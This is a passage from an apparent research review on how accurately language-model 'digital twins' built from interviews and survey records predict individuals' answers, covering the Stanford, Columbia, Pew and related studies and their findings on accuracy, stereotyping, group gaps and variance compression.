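An auditor who knows the right answer may read evidence into a transcript, so Su and colleagues repeated the audit with the answers and predictions hidden. The auditor found some relevant evidence in 52% of cases, but an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question in only 9 of 782. Where it found evidence, the option the evidence favoured was the person's actual choice 35% of the time, whereas the most common answer was right in 48% of the same cases.

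Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits rather than decision policies. A trait is a general tendency, such as being kind or cautious, while a decision policy determines what someone does when two things they care about conflict. Marian's story about driving students home shows that she is kind and will bend a rule. That is relevant to whether she would report another driver who took a child home after the parents had said no, but it is consistent with either choice.

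The same transcripts did contain information about personality. Participants had reported their type on the Myers–Briggs, a popular classification of people into 16 types. When GPT-5 had two guesses, adding the follow-up questions raised its success rate from 33% to 54%. This is weaker support for the distinction than it may seem, because the sample is small, the types are crude, and the same follow-ups made no detectable difference to predictions of the Big Five.

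Su and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer the dilemmas a second time, so nobody knows how many answers participants would have repeated. The set included five pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same side in only 33% of the pairs. GPT-5 with no information about the person did so in 60%. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since a change of setting can matter to people. But if many answers depended on the wording or the moment, no interview could have predicted them, and the test would be part of the reason the predictions failed.

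These results agree with the Stanford coverage figures, which also show that interviews seldom answer moral questions. They conflict with the Stanford finding that a transcript helps even where it contains no clear evidence. The most likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. Faint signs of religion or ideology help predict GSS attitudes but not how someone treats an unreliable friend. The samples and the length of the interviews may also matter. Park and colleagues interviewed Americans aged 18 to 84 from across the political spectrum for twice as long, so their participants differed more and their transcripts provided more material for detecting those differences.

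### Follow-up questions and similar tasks

The Stanford interviewer asked each participant roughly 82 unscripted follow-up questions. These make the interview feel like a conversation, but it is unclear whether they improve the simulation. Su and colleagues had 26 of their participants also answer four fixed follow-ups, such as one about a time they broke a rule they usually follow. GPT-5's accuracy was about the same with the tailored questions (40.2%) as with the fixed ones (39.4%).

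A larger experiment reached the same result in consumer research. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American homeowners to one of two interviews about replacing windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 homeowners follow-up questions, while the other 154 recorded answers to a fixed list of questions. People interviewed by the AI talked for nearly twice as long (8.1 minutes against 4.3) and covered more themes. The researchers then had a Gemini model predict each person's reactions to two mailed advertisements, two commercials and two sets of marketing claims, none of which had come up in the interviews.

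The simulations' ratings of the advertisements and commercials scored 0.743 with the AI interviews and 0.742 with the fixed ones, using a lenient formula based on distance. The two versions were equally close when ranking the claims. Demographics alone gave 0.731 and 0.726 for the two groups' ratings, so the interviews added only about 0.01 to 0.02. The extra talk in the AI interviews was valuable for finding customer needs, as they brought up 238 distinct needs, against 188 from the fixed interviews.

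Deng, Liu and colleagues chose new advertisements partly because they were concerned that some of the Stanford study's accuracy may come from leakage, meaning that the input already contains information very close to the answers. The study's interview covers many of the same parts of life as the GSS, including politics, values and family. The coverage analysis partly answers this concern, since participants had stated only about a tenth of the answers, but a broad interview about someone's life is still unusually well matched to a broad survey about the same things. Park and colleagues themselves warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting to predict views on exercise.

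A single similar example helped most. When the simulation also received a person's ratings of one commercial and their reasons, it predicted their ratings of the other commercial better, and the same was true of the mailed advertisements. Average accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, a gain more than three times as large as that from the whole AI interview. Much of this may come from learning how generously the person rates, since someone who gives one advertisement fives will often give the next one fives too. Rankings can't benefit from this, because everyone has to put one claim first and one last, and the similar example made no significant difference to ranking predictions.

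The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for their reactions with those the simulations gave. Another model scored how far the person's reasons could be traced to the interview and how closely the simulation's reasoning matched theirs. Higher scores on both measures were associated with more accurate predictions, and the match in reasoning had the stronger association. The direction of cause is unclear, because a simulation that happens to guess that someone disliked a commercial will give reasons for disliking it, and these will resemble the person's own.

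The simulation still made errors when Deng, Liu and colleagues gave it the person's own explanation of their reaction to the very item it had to predict. Accuracy on the ratings rose only to 0.815. On the claims, agreement between the predicted and actual order reached 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

### Reorganizing a person's record

If the relevance of the material matters more than the amount, sorting it before giving it to the model might help. Two University of Chicago studies tried this with Twin-2K-500, the Columbia group's public dataset of about 2,000 people.

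In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model turn each person's answers into a three-part profile. "Background" covers who the person is and what they know and believe. "Decision procedure" describes how they reason and deal with uncertainty, and "evaluation" describes what they value, including their attitudes to money and risk. The researchers tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 people. Replacing the full list of answers with the profile raised accuracy by 1.27 points for nano and 1.19 for mini.

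To check whether the profile helped only by being shorter, Ye and colleagues had the same model write an ordinary description of each person at the same length. The three-part profile was still better by 1.05 points on nano, but the 0.57-point difference on mini could be chance. Neither deleting the headings nor letting the profile writer speculate more freely about the person made a detectable difference. Most of the benefit came from the section on what people value, which raised the score of a profile containing the other two sections by 1.44 and 1.22 points. The section on how they reason made no significant improvement overall.

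These small gains depend on how the questions are weighted. A third of the scored questions asked whether the person would buy a grocery product at a given price, and most of the improvement came from those questions. The dataset's usual scoring gives each of the 17 tasks equal weight, so the shopping questions count as only one task. Under that scoring, the profile beats the full record only on mini, and the section on values no longer raises the overall score. On a task about whether people continue with something because they have already paid for it, adding that section lowered accuracy by 7 points on nano and 11 on mini.

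Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, concentrated on the shopping questions and went further in cutting the record. Their system first reads the questions and proposes characteristics that might matter. It then finds survey answers that reveal each characteristic and measures

value of a characteristic = accuracy with this evidence − accuracy without it,

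averaged over 20 people and 20 products. Of six proposed characteristics, two had a positive value and stayed. One was restraint in spending, and the other was a preference for unusual brands. Together they used only seven of a person's survey answers. Finally, the system writes a rule for applying them. A dislike of popular brands, for instance, should count against a well-known supermarket's own label but has no bearing on how much the person is willing to pay.

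The researchers tested the result on 30 new people and 20 new products, using answers given on two occasions. With all the survey answers in the prompt, GPT-5.4 nano predicted 57.3% of the purchase decisions from the first occasion and 55.8% of those from the second. With the seven answers and the rule, it predicted 62.3% and 62.6%. People gave the same answer on both occasions 85% of the time. The choice of evidence mattered, because accuracy fell back to about 57% and 56% when the researchers substituted characteristics that had failed the test.

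This fits the Stanford finding that most of a transcript can be removed without much loss, and also indicates that removing irrelevant material can help. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, which are better at picking out the relevant material themselves. The full GPT-5.4 model, given all the survey answers, reached about 61% on both occasions, and its difference from nano with the seven answers could be chance. Unlike ordinary prompting, the method had also learned from 400 purchase decisions by other people, so part of its gain may be the effect of training that Park and colleagues measured with Qwen.

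A further test by Deng, Ye and Candogan suggests that much of the accuracy has little to do with the individual. They trained simple decision trees on the same 400 decisions, using product features and the seven survey answers. The trees were right 65.8% of the time on the second set of decisions, better than the language model. Their accuracy was exactly the same when the researchers shuffled the survey answers so that each person had somebody else's, so all of it came from patterns in which products people tend to buy. Trees that used a score for each of the two characteristics did better with the right person's data, but only by 3.3 points (68.5% against 65.2%).

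The method was even less useful in the dataset's experiments on biases in judgment. The researchers built nine sets of evidence for these experiments, on topics such as how a person deals with small risks or judges probabilities. None made the simulations detectably more accurate than giving the model no information about the person.

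## Tests on newly written questions

In most tests so far, a simulation fills in a missing answer from an existing survey or experiment. The GSS is decades old, and textbooks retell the classic experiments on judgment, so a language model's training data may include how people usually respond. An assistant acting for Marian would often face questions that have never appeared in a survey. The Columbia group tested its digital twins on such questions, using people whose answers to hundreds of other questions it already had.

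### The people behind the twins

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Americans in four waves, a week or two apart, in early 2025. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, 2,058 finished all four, which took an average of 145 minutes in total.

The first three waves contained 500 questions. Of these, 279 came from personality tests of traits such as anxiety, empathy and the need to feel unique. Another 85 tested reasoning and knowledge, 34 measured economic preferences such as patience and dislike of risk, and 14 asked for demographic facts. The remaining 88 included 48 from classic experiments on judgment and 40 that asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price. The fourth wave repeated these 88 questions to measure how consistently people answered them.

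In a first test, Toubia and colleagues hid the 88 answers and had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, predict them from the rest of the record. By the Columbia group's distance formula, the twins were 72% accurate, compared with 82% for people's own second answers, which gives a normalized accuracy of 88%. Random answers would have been 59% accurate by the same formula, so the twins closed only 56% of the gap between random guessing and the retest. Other models and ways of presenting the record were between 68% and 72% accurate.

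The twins also reproduced about half the effects that people showed in the experiments. Like people, they were more willing to gamble when a choice was described in terms of losses rather than gains. But people judged a doctor's decision to operate more favourably when the operation succeeded, while the twins approved of the decision regardless of the result.

These experiments are famous, so even the successes are hard to interpret. A twin may show a well-known effect because of the person's record, or because the model learned the usual result from its training text.

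### Nineteen studies with the same people

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 more studies. Of these participants, 1,784 took part, according to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a Scimex news release on the project. Different team members designed the studies. Some repeated published experiments, and others were new or came from unpublished research. Participants said whether they would share a news story, how they felt about employers using algorithms to choose staff, and whether a digital certificate would make a luxury product more impressive.

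The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, meaning that they publicly recorded in advance which answers they would score. For each participant, they gave GPT-4.1 the full record, about 128,000 characters long, followed by the new questionnaire with its answers blanked out. They told the model to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". In experiments with several versions of a question, each twin got the same version as the person it simulated.

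Two of the studies suggest that the worry about famous experiments was justified. One tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The participants showed it when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. The twins showed no effect for green energy but a strong one for organ donation, the subject of a well-known 2003 paper. In the other study, researchers reminded people to think about accuracy before sharing news. The reminder made the twins more selective, as earlier research had found with people, but it had no reliable effect on the participants.

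Experts could not easily predict such differences. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, students and managers, to forecast the average results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The 95% confidence interval of the forecasts contained the human result in all five experiments, but the twins' result in only two.

### What the personal record added

The twins' average accuracy was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with only the 14 demographic facts, and 0.734 with no information about the participant. Random answers scored 0.629. The difference between the full record and demographics could easily be due to chance. About 88% of the full record's improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond, without any information about the participant.

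The record made more difference to the across-person correlation, which was 0.20 with the full record and 0.145 with demographics. With the full record, the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and statistically reliable for 128. The twins' answers therefore weakly predicted which people would give higher or lower answers.

These two results may seem to conflict, but correlations this low imply almost no gain in accuracy. If a simulation's predictions correlate r with people's answers, the smallest typical error it can achieve is

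typical error = σ × √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how much they vary. A correlation of 0.145 gives 0.989σ and a correlation of 0.197, the unrounded figure for the full record, gives 0.980σ. The error is less than 1% smaller. The demographic twins were off by 0.254 of the scale on average, so an improvement of that size would raise accuracy by about 0.002, which is what Peng and colleagues found.

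Larger gains in correlation can also be hard to see in the accuracy score. The "lack of control" question, mentioned earlier, came from a study in which some participants wrote about a time they felt grateful or out of control and then rated their feelings. The full record greatly improved the correlation and cut the average error by 14%, from 0.108 to 0.093 of the scale. Peng and colleagues call accuracy virtually unchanged. The score barely moved because even the demographic twins were already close to most people's ratings.

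Whether such a gain is useful depends on the task. A counsellor who can call only a few of the participants could use the twins to decide whom to call first. But someone who wants to know how much control Marian feels she has would learn little more from her full record than from her demographics.

*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The *Science News* article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) summarized it as finding that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they simulate. This describes the accuracy results fairly but leaves out the twins' limited success at ranking people.

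### Easier and harder subjects

Peng and colleagues labelled each outcome by subject and type of question, then estimated how each label related to the correlation. The twins did better on social matters, such as conflict, helping others and judging other people's behaviour. They also did better on personality, reasoning and people's dealings with technology.

The twins did worse on politics and on judgments of whether something was good or bad. Correlations were also lower when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, apparently because the twins chose that answer more often than people did. These comparisons are rough, since many outcomes had several labels and only 6 concerned personality and 12 politics. The political outcomes also differed from ordinary questions about party positions. For example, one study asked what participants thought of someone who donates to both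 parties, and a participant's own party does little to predict their answer.

Results varied more between studies than these averages suggest. The twins' ratings of how creative ideas were did not correlate significantly with their humans' ratings. In a study of online advertising, the twins as a group ranked practices from least to most intrusive much as people did, but there was almost no correlation between how intrusive a person found the practices and how intrusive their twin did.

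### Other models and trained predictors

Peng and colleagues repeated the studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, to find out whether GPT-4.1 was the problem. None did significantly better. The best results came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature (how randomly it chooses words) reduced to zero, which raised the correlation to 0.23 and accuracy to 0.752.

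They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the original 500 questions, but this did not help. Fine-tuning worked better for Park and colleagues at Stanford, but their model was trained on other people's answers to the questions it had to predict, while the Columbia model was trained only on the old questions. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

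To test how well the record could predict the new answers, Peng and colleagues also trained gradient-boosted decision trees, the method that Park and colleagues used on the GSS, on some participants' answers to each new question and tested them on the rest. Even when the trees were trained on 650 people, their average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation matched that of trees trained on about 180 people, but their accuracy only matched that of trees trained on about 75.

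This reflects well on the language model, which had no answers to the new questions to learn from. It also indicates that the 500 original answers contain limited information about the new ones, at least in a form that decision trees can use. Some of the new answers may also have been unstable. Participants answered the new questions only once, so the consistency of their answers is unknown. The 82% retest figure comes from the older experiments and shopping questions.

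### Closer to the model than to the person

Peng and colleagues also compared each twin's answers with GPT-4.1's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from their humans' answers but only 0.175 away from the default. The default was 0.266 away from people's answers, so adding the personal record brought the answers only 0.014 closer to the person's.

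Peng and colleagues consider this a distortion, which they call insufficient individuation. They argue that the model's priors still influence its answers too much after it is given the record. As further evidence, they note that the twins' answers vary less than people's.

However, staying close to the default is also what a good forecaster does when it has little to go on. Suppose that the default equals the average answer and that a simulation makes the best possible use of information that gives it a correlation of r. Its typical distances are then

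from the default: r × σ

from the person: √(1 − r²) × σ.

The simulation is closer to the default than to the person whenever the correlation r is below about 0.71. At r = 0.20, even an ideal simulation would be 0.20σ from the default and 0.98σ from the person, or about five times closer to the default.

By this standard, the Columbia twins moved too far from the default. Their distance from it was about 70% of their distance from the person, instead of 20%. Some of this movement may have corrected mistakes in the default that affected everyone, but much of the rest apparently went in directions that did not suit the individual.

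Whether the twins should depart further from the default depends on their purpose. Researchers who want a simulated sample to vary as much as a real one need larger departures. An assistant meant to make the best guess about Marian should depart only as far as the evidence about her justifies. With as little evidence as these twins had, its answer to a new question would mostly be the model's default, with a small adjustment for Marian.

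Zhang and Ma found a related pattern when they reran the original Columbia experiments. In every task, the twins' answers tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. Any imperfect forecast does this to some extent, so the pattern alone does not show that the model is not using the record.

### Why the Stanford simulations moved further

Park and colleagues made a similar comparison on the GSS in their November 2026 revision and got the opposite result. Their combined simulations matched the person's answer 73% of the time and matched the model's default answer 64% of the time. The two studies differ in how they measured closeness, which model they used, and how similar the test questions were to the material in the prompt.

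The difference in measures probably does not explain the reversal. Columbia averaged distances along a scale, while Stanford counted exact matches. But a simulation with little information also stays near the default when only exact matches count, because it does best by giving the most likely answer. A general correction applied to everyone may explain some of the Stanford simulations' distance from the default, but it cannot explain all of it, because the simulations were 13.5 points more accurate than even the modal baseline.

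The choice of model may explain some of the difference. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any of the models in the Columbia checks. But on their own data that model was only about four points more accurate than GPT-4o, and several newer models show no real improvement over GPT-4.1 mini on the Columbia data. Zhang and Ma tested six models on the original 88 questions, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4, and found accuracies from 67.8% to 72.0%.

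Among the newer models, Gemma 4 reproduced 5 of 16 experimental effects and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Two older DeepSeek models predicted individuals' answers slightly more accurately than V4-Flash but reproduced only 7 effects each. A model can therefore get better at reproducing how groups react without getting better at predicting how each person answers.

The most likely explanation is that Stanford's test questions were closer to the material in the prompt. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too much, but a combined simulation still predicts a person's GSS answers from their other GSS answers and a broad interview about their life. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions about luxury certificates and hiring algorithms from personality scores and shopping decisions. Studies that draw their test questions from the same survey as the input support this explanation.

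### Questions from the same survey

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. They simulated 500 people with three language models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They took 949 questions from the survey's 2023 round, randomly chose 183 for the models to predict, and gave the models each person's answers to the rest. They excluded 38 basic demographic questions from the random selection, so the models always received those answers.

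| What Qwen 3 received | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | about 65% | 0 |
| Demographic answers | 70.6% | 0.27 |
| All 766 available answers | 76.2% | 0.50 |

In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, the full record raised accuracy by 10.8 points compared with no information, while the equivalent gain in the Columbia mega-study was 1.4 points. The accuracy formulas are much the same, although Kinzinger and Hartmann require an exact match when the options have no natural order. Their best results across all models and settings were an accuracy of 78.8%, from Gemma 4, and a correlation of 0.59, from Qwen 3. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so model strength is unlikely to explain the larger gain.

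The subject matter of the questions is a better explanation. About 22% of the test questions concerned migration and integration, 16% housing and household equipment, and 15% employment. Only seven of the 183 fell under attitudes, values and personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicates, but facts about someone's job still limit their possible answers to other questions about work. If Marian says she is retired, for instance, a simulation can infer much about her commute and her employer. Much of this test therefore measured how well the models could reconstruct people's circumstances, which is easier than predicting an opinion on an unfamiliar subject.

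Accuracy also rose as the researchers added more answers, though most of the gain came from the first three quarters of them. A random selection of questions did just as well as the same number of questions on which people differed most, which the researchers had expected to be the most useful. Deng, Ye and Candogan, by contrast, improved their predictions of grocery purchases by cutting the record to seven answers. The two findings are compatible, because a few relevant answers may be enough for one narrow subject, while a test covering many subjects needs a broad record.

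Attitudes can be harder to predict even from the same survey. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people aged 50 and over in France, Germany and Spain. They used a small version of Qwen 3 and gave it about 175 of each person's answers to a European survey on ageing. They tested the simulations on five questions related to retirement, such as how likely people thought they were to be working full-time after 63, and ten on other subjects, such as health and job satisfaction. For comparison, they built simulations from seven demographic facts about each person and trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on other people's answers to each question.

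| Question | Demographic simulation | Survey simulation | Trained on others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The figures are correlations across people. The other 12 questions had fixed answer categories, and Garzón and colleagues scored them with a measure that combines how often the model was right when it chose an answer with what share of the people who gave that answer it identified. The survey simulations beat the demographic ones on 14 of the 15 questions and tied on the other. The trained forest beat the survey simulations on 11, so the people's records contained information that the language model did not use.

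Garzón and colleagues acknowledge that when the simulations predicted an answer, their input still included closely related questions. These questions also helped the forest, so they do not explain its lead. But the results probably overestimate how well such simulations would handle an unrelated question. Even with the related questions, the survey simulations overestimated low expectations of living to a given age and underestimated high ones.

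Garzón and colleagues then used questions from outside the input survey. An earlier American study had found that people's retirement saving was related to how much they think about the future, how willing they are to take financial risks and how much they know about retirement planning, and that the effect of each factor depends on the others. The researchers gave that study's questions to simulations of people who had taken the GSS in 2004. Each factor was related to saving in both kinds of simulation, but the effects depended on one another only in the survey simulations. Some of these effects had the wrong size or direction. The people being simulated had never answered the new questions, so the test could not show whether any individual prediction was right.

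Zhang and Ma varied the relevance of the input more directly by having several models predict participants' answers to a Big Five questionnaire from different parts of the Columbia record. The parts most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the full record and occasionally better, while demographics alone did worse. This fits the other studies, in which a personal record helps most when it contains something close to the question.

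### Whether the scores have the same meaning

A twin can predict someone's personality scores fairly well and still answer the questionnaire differently. Psychologists check for this with tests of measurement invariance, which examine whether a questionnaire works the same way for two groups. One requirement is that each question is as strongly related to the trait it measures in one group as in the other. Suppose "worries a lot" and "can be moody" both measure neuroticism. Many people worry without being moody, but a language model may answer both questions in nearly the same way because they belong to the same well-known trait.

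Zhang and Ma found that none of their comparisons between people and twins met this requirement. More than half of the questions were more strongly related to their trait in one group than in the other, often in the twins. These differences were most common for neuroticism and openness. A one-point difference between two twins' neuroticism scores therefore may not mean the same thing as a one-point difference between two people's scores.

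The researchers also tested whether twins respond to changing circumstances, using a survey that had questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some prompts gave the date of the survey round or described what was happening at the time. For three of the four models, accuracy differed by no more than about half a percentage point between versions of the prompt. When the researchers checked, the models usually recognized the date and events, but they did not use this information to make better predictions. The events may also have had little effect on how people answered these questions, in which case knowing about them could not have helped much.

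## Errors by group and in whole samples

A simulation method that is accurate on average may still work badly for some kinds of people. Even if it works equally well for everyone, the simulated sample may differ from the real one in its averages, spread or divisions of opinion. These problems matter most to people who want to replace a survey with simulations. Some companies already ask AI what people would think instead of asking people, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling.

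### Gaps in accuracy between groups

Park and colleagues measure unequal accuracy with a figure called the demographic parity difference:

gap = accuracy for the best-predicted group − accuracy for the worst-predicted group.

If simulations match 64% of liberals' answers, 61% of conservatives' and 57% of moderates', the gap by ideology is 7 points. The gap doesn't show which group was simulated least accurately. It also can't be negative, so chance differences between small groups will produce some gap even when the simulations are equally good for everyone. Researchers can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by shuffling the group labels among participants and recalculating.

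The 2024 version of the Stanford paper reported that interviews reduced the gaps by both race and ideology. The November 2026 revision, which used a newer model, supports only part of this. On the General Social Survey (GSS), the gap by ideology was 7.9 points with demographic simulations and 6.9 with interview simulations, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap fell to 4.5 points with survey simulations and 5.2 with combined ones, and both reductions were statistically reliable.

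Interviews alone widened the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups, from about 1.8 points with demographic simulations to 3.6. As long as the groups cover the whole sample, predictions still improved for every group, though more for some than others. The sample's average lies between the best and worst groups. Interview simulations averaged 69.4%, so with a gap of 3.6 points, accuracy for the worst-predicted group was at least 65.8%. Demographic simulations averaged 60.4%, so with a gap of about 1.8 points, accuracy for the best-predicted group was at most about 62.2%.

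Some groups are also harder to predict because their members repeat fewer of their answers when retested. Park and colleagues therefore calculated the same gap for participants' retest consistency.

| GSS gap by | Demographic simulation | Combined simulation | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
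| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |

The gaps between groups that remained in the combined simulations were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people repeated their own answers. Unstable answers could plausibly explain the remaining gaps, though gaps of equal size could still involve different groups. Religious attendance was an exception to the improvement, as its gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. Gaps by gender never exceeded 0.8 points. On the Big Five and the economic games, most gaps were no larger than shuffling the group labels would produce.

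The Columbia mega-study, which tested digital twins on newly written questions, found that accuracy differed between groups even when the twins were given a full personal record. Peng and colleagues calculated each twin's accuracy across all the questions, then trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict it from the participant's 14 demographic answers. They varied one characteristic at a time while holding the others constant. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance.

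These differences may arise partly because the text used to train language models over-represents some groups, and partly because of how the study measured accuracy. Participants answered the new questions only once, so nobody knows whether the poorly predicted groups were also less consistent in their own answers. The Columbia formula also gives partial credit for near misses, which raises scores when both the person and the twin answer near the middle of a scale. If people with moderate politics choose middling answers more often, their twins will score better even if they represent those people no better.

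The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published its own test in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys made with digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew's twins stood for individuals, but these errors are in the estimates the twins produced together. A simulated survey can match many individual Republicans and still give a badly wrong figure for the share of Republicans who hold a view, so Pew's result and the Stanford gaps measure different kinds of error.

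### Answering for the group instead of the person

Suppose Marian is a conservative who opposes the death penalty, and says in her interview that her cousin spent nine years in prison for a crime he did not commit. If her simulation answers that she favours the death penalty, it has stereotyped her by giving the most common answer among conservatives, although the transcript contains a good reason to expect a different one.

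Both research teams looked for stereotyping by comparing each detailed simulation with one built from the same person's demographics. Peng and colleagues found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with the full record differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers and 0.252 from the real people's answers. They conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics instead of the rest of the record.

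That conclusion is stronger than the distances alone can support, because a good forecaster with little to go on stays close to the demographic answer, just as with the model default. If both kinds of twin made the best possible use of their information, the typical distance between their answers would be

σ × √(r²_full − r²_demographic),

where σ is again the standard deviation of people's answers and each r is the correlation between that kind of twin and people. With the Columbia correlations of 0.197 and 0.145, this comes to 0.13σ, while the full twin would still be 0.98σ away from the person. An ideal twin with so little useful information would therefore be about seven times closer to the demographic twin than to the person. The actual twins were only about twice as close. They departed from the demographic answer quite often, but many of the departures did not bring them closer to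 the individual.

Park and colleagues compared how often a simulation agreed with the person and how often it agreed with the demographic simulation. When the person and the demographic simulation gave the same answer, a match counted equally for both, so only questions on which they differed could affect the comparison. Persona simulations, built from a paragraph of self-description, agreed with the demographic simulation more often than with the person, by 15.6 points. Combined simulations agreed with the person more often, but by only 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.1).

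This lead is small given that the simulations had a two-hour interview and a long list of survey answers. However, some of the agreement with the demographic simulation may be unrelated to demographics. The same language model produced both sets of answers, so any general tendency, such as avoiding extreme options, would make them more alike.

The two teams probably got opposite results because the Stanford questions were closer to the material in the prompt, which also explains their opposite results on the model default. To avoid stereotyping Marian on an unfamiliar subject, someone would need to ask her about something closer to that subject.

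### Political and technological leanings

Simulations can also lean in one direction across a whole sample. Park and colleagues tested for a political lean on 92 GSS questions whose answers correlate with ideology, and found only tiny shifts. The demographic simulations gave answers that were 0.03 standard deviations more liberal, and the combined simulations gave answers that were 0.01 more conservative.

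A small average shift can hide larger errors that cancel out. If a simulated sample is too liberal on gun control and too conservative by the same amount on welfare spending, its overall lean is zero, but both estimates are wrong. On individual GSS questions, the combined simulations' average answer was typically 0.16 standard deviations away from the participants' average, far more than the overall lean.

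Peng and colleagues looked for leanings on a wider range of subjects. Besides their 164 individual outcomes, they had preregistered 31 broader comparisons between people and twins. On several of these, the twins' answers were more favourable than the participants' to other people and to collective action. The twins more often answered that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers were more supportive of government regulation of fees and surcharges and of paying taxes for better healthcare for everyone.

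The twins' answers were also more favourable to technology than people's. The twins expressed more acceptance of employers using algorithms to choose staff and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive, but they reported using Netflix and TikTok less. In a study where participants rated the creativity of ideas, the twins rated ideas lower for having come from humans.

Some of these differences, such as the support for regulation and healthcare taxes, fit a liberal lean in American politics. Others have no obvious place on a left-right scale, so the Stanford test would not detect them. Peng and colleagues chose these examples from the 31 comparisons after seeing the results and had not predicted which way the twins would lean, so the overall pattern is more tentative than the individual differences. They also could not identify the source of the pattern, which might be the training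 text, later training on human feedback, or standing instructions given to the model.

Whatever its source, an average bias could affect individual users. If Marian's assistant underestimates how intrusive she finds online tracking, it may agree to data collection that she would have refused. The same bias would cause the same kind of mistake for many other users.

### Averages and spread

Park and colleagues compared whole samples using eight measures of distortion, based on earlier criticisms of simulated surveys. Interviews and survey answers reduced seven of the distortions. They did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games, meaning choices too close to those that earn the most money.

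| Measure | Demographic simulation | Combined simulation | Participants | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variation along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
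| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |

The error in average answers is the absolute difference between the simulated and actual averages, divided by the standard deviation of the participants' answers. In the mega-study, this error was 0.35 even for twins with the full record, and the difference was statistically reliable for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of ten people would be expected to have roughly this much error. By the same rough calculation, the combined Stanford simulations do about as well as a survey of 40 people. A real survey becomes more precise as more people answer it, but adding simulated respondents does not remove this error.

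Even if simulations got a group's average right, they could still understate how much its members disagree. Say five of Marian's neighbours rate their support for a new school tax at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while their simulations answer 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Both averages are 3, but the standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 0.89, so the simulations have 63% of the real spread. Researchers call this variance compression. Someone who saw only the simulated answers would not know that one neighbour strongly supports the tax and another strongly opposes it.

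The distance between answer distributions, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. In the example, one answer has to move from 1 to 2 and another from 5 to 4, which is two steps among five people, or an average of 0.4 steps per person. The distance reflects differences in both the average and the shape of the distribution.

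The Columbia mega-study found variance compression on 154 of its 164 outcomes, meaning that the twins' answers varied less than people's. Pew's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar problem, with synthetic respondents making some answers look nearly universal. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. These two errors can occur together, because nearly all simulated Democrats may give one answer and nearly all simulated Republicans another.

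### Attitudes that fit together too well

Real people hold combinations of views that don't fit a political stereotype. The same person may support school prayer, want more money for public transport and have no strong opinion on gun permits. Simulated people's views tend to be more predictable, and Park and colleagues measured this in three ways.

The simplest measure is the average absolute correlation between people's answers to pairs of questions. Among the participants, it was only 0.12, so a person's answer to one question usually reveals little about their answer to another. In the demographic simulations, it was 0.36. This distortion is called over-constraint because each simulated answer limits the others too much.

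The second measure asks how much of the variation in everyone's answers a single score per person could account for. Principal component analysis is a statistical method that finds the best such score, which might turn out to resemble a position from left to right. If k questions all have the same correlation r with one another, the share of the variation it accounts for is

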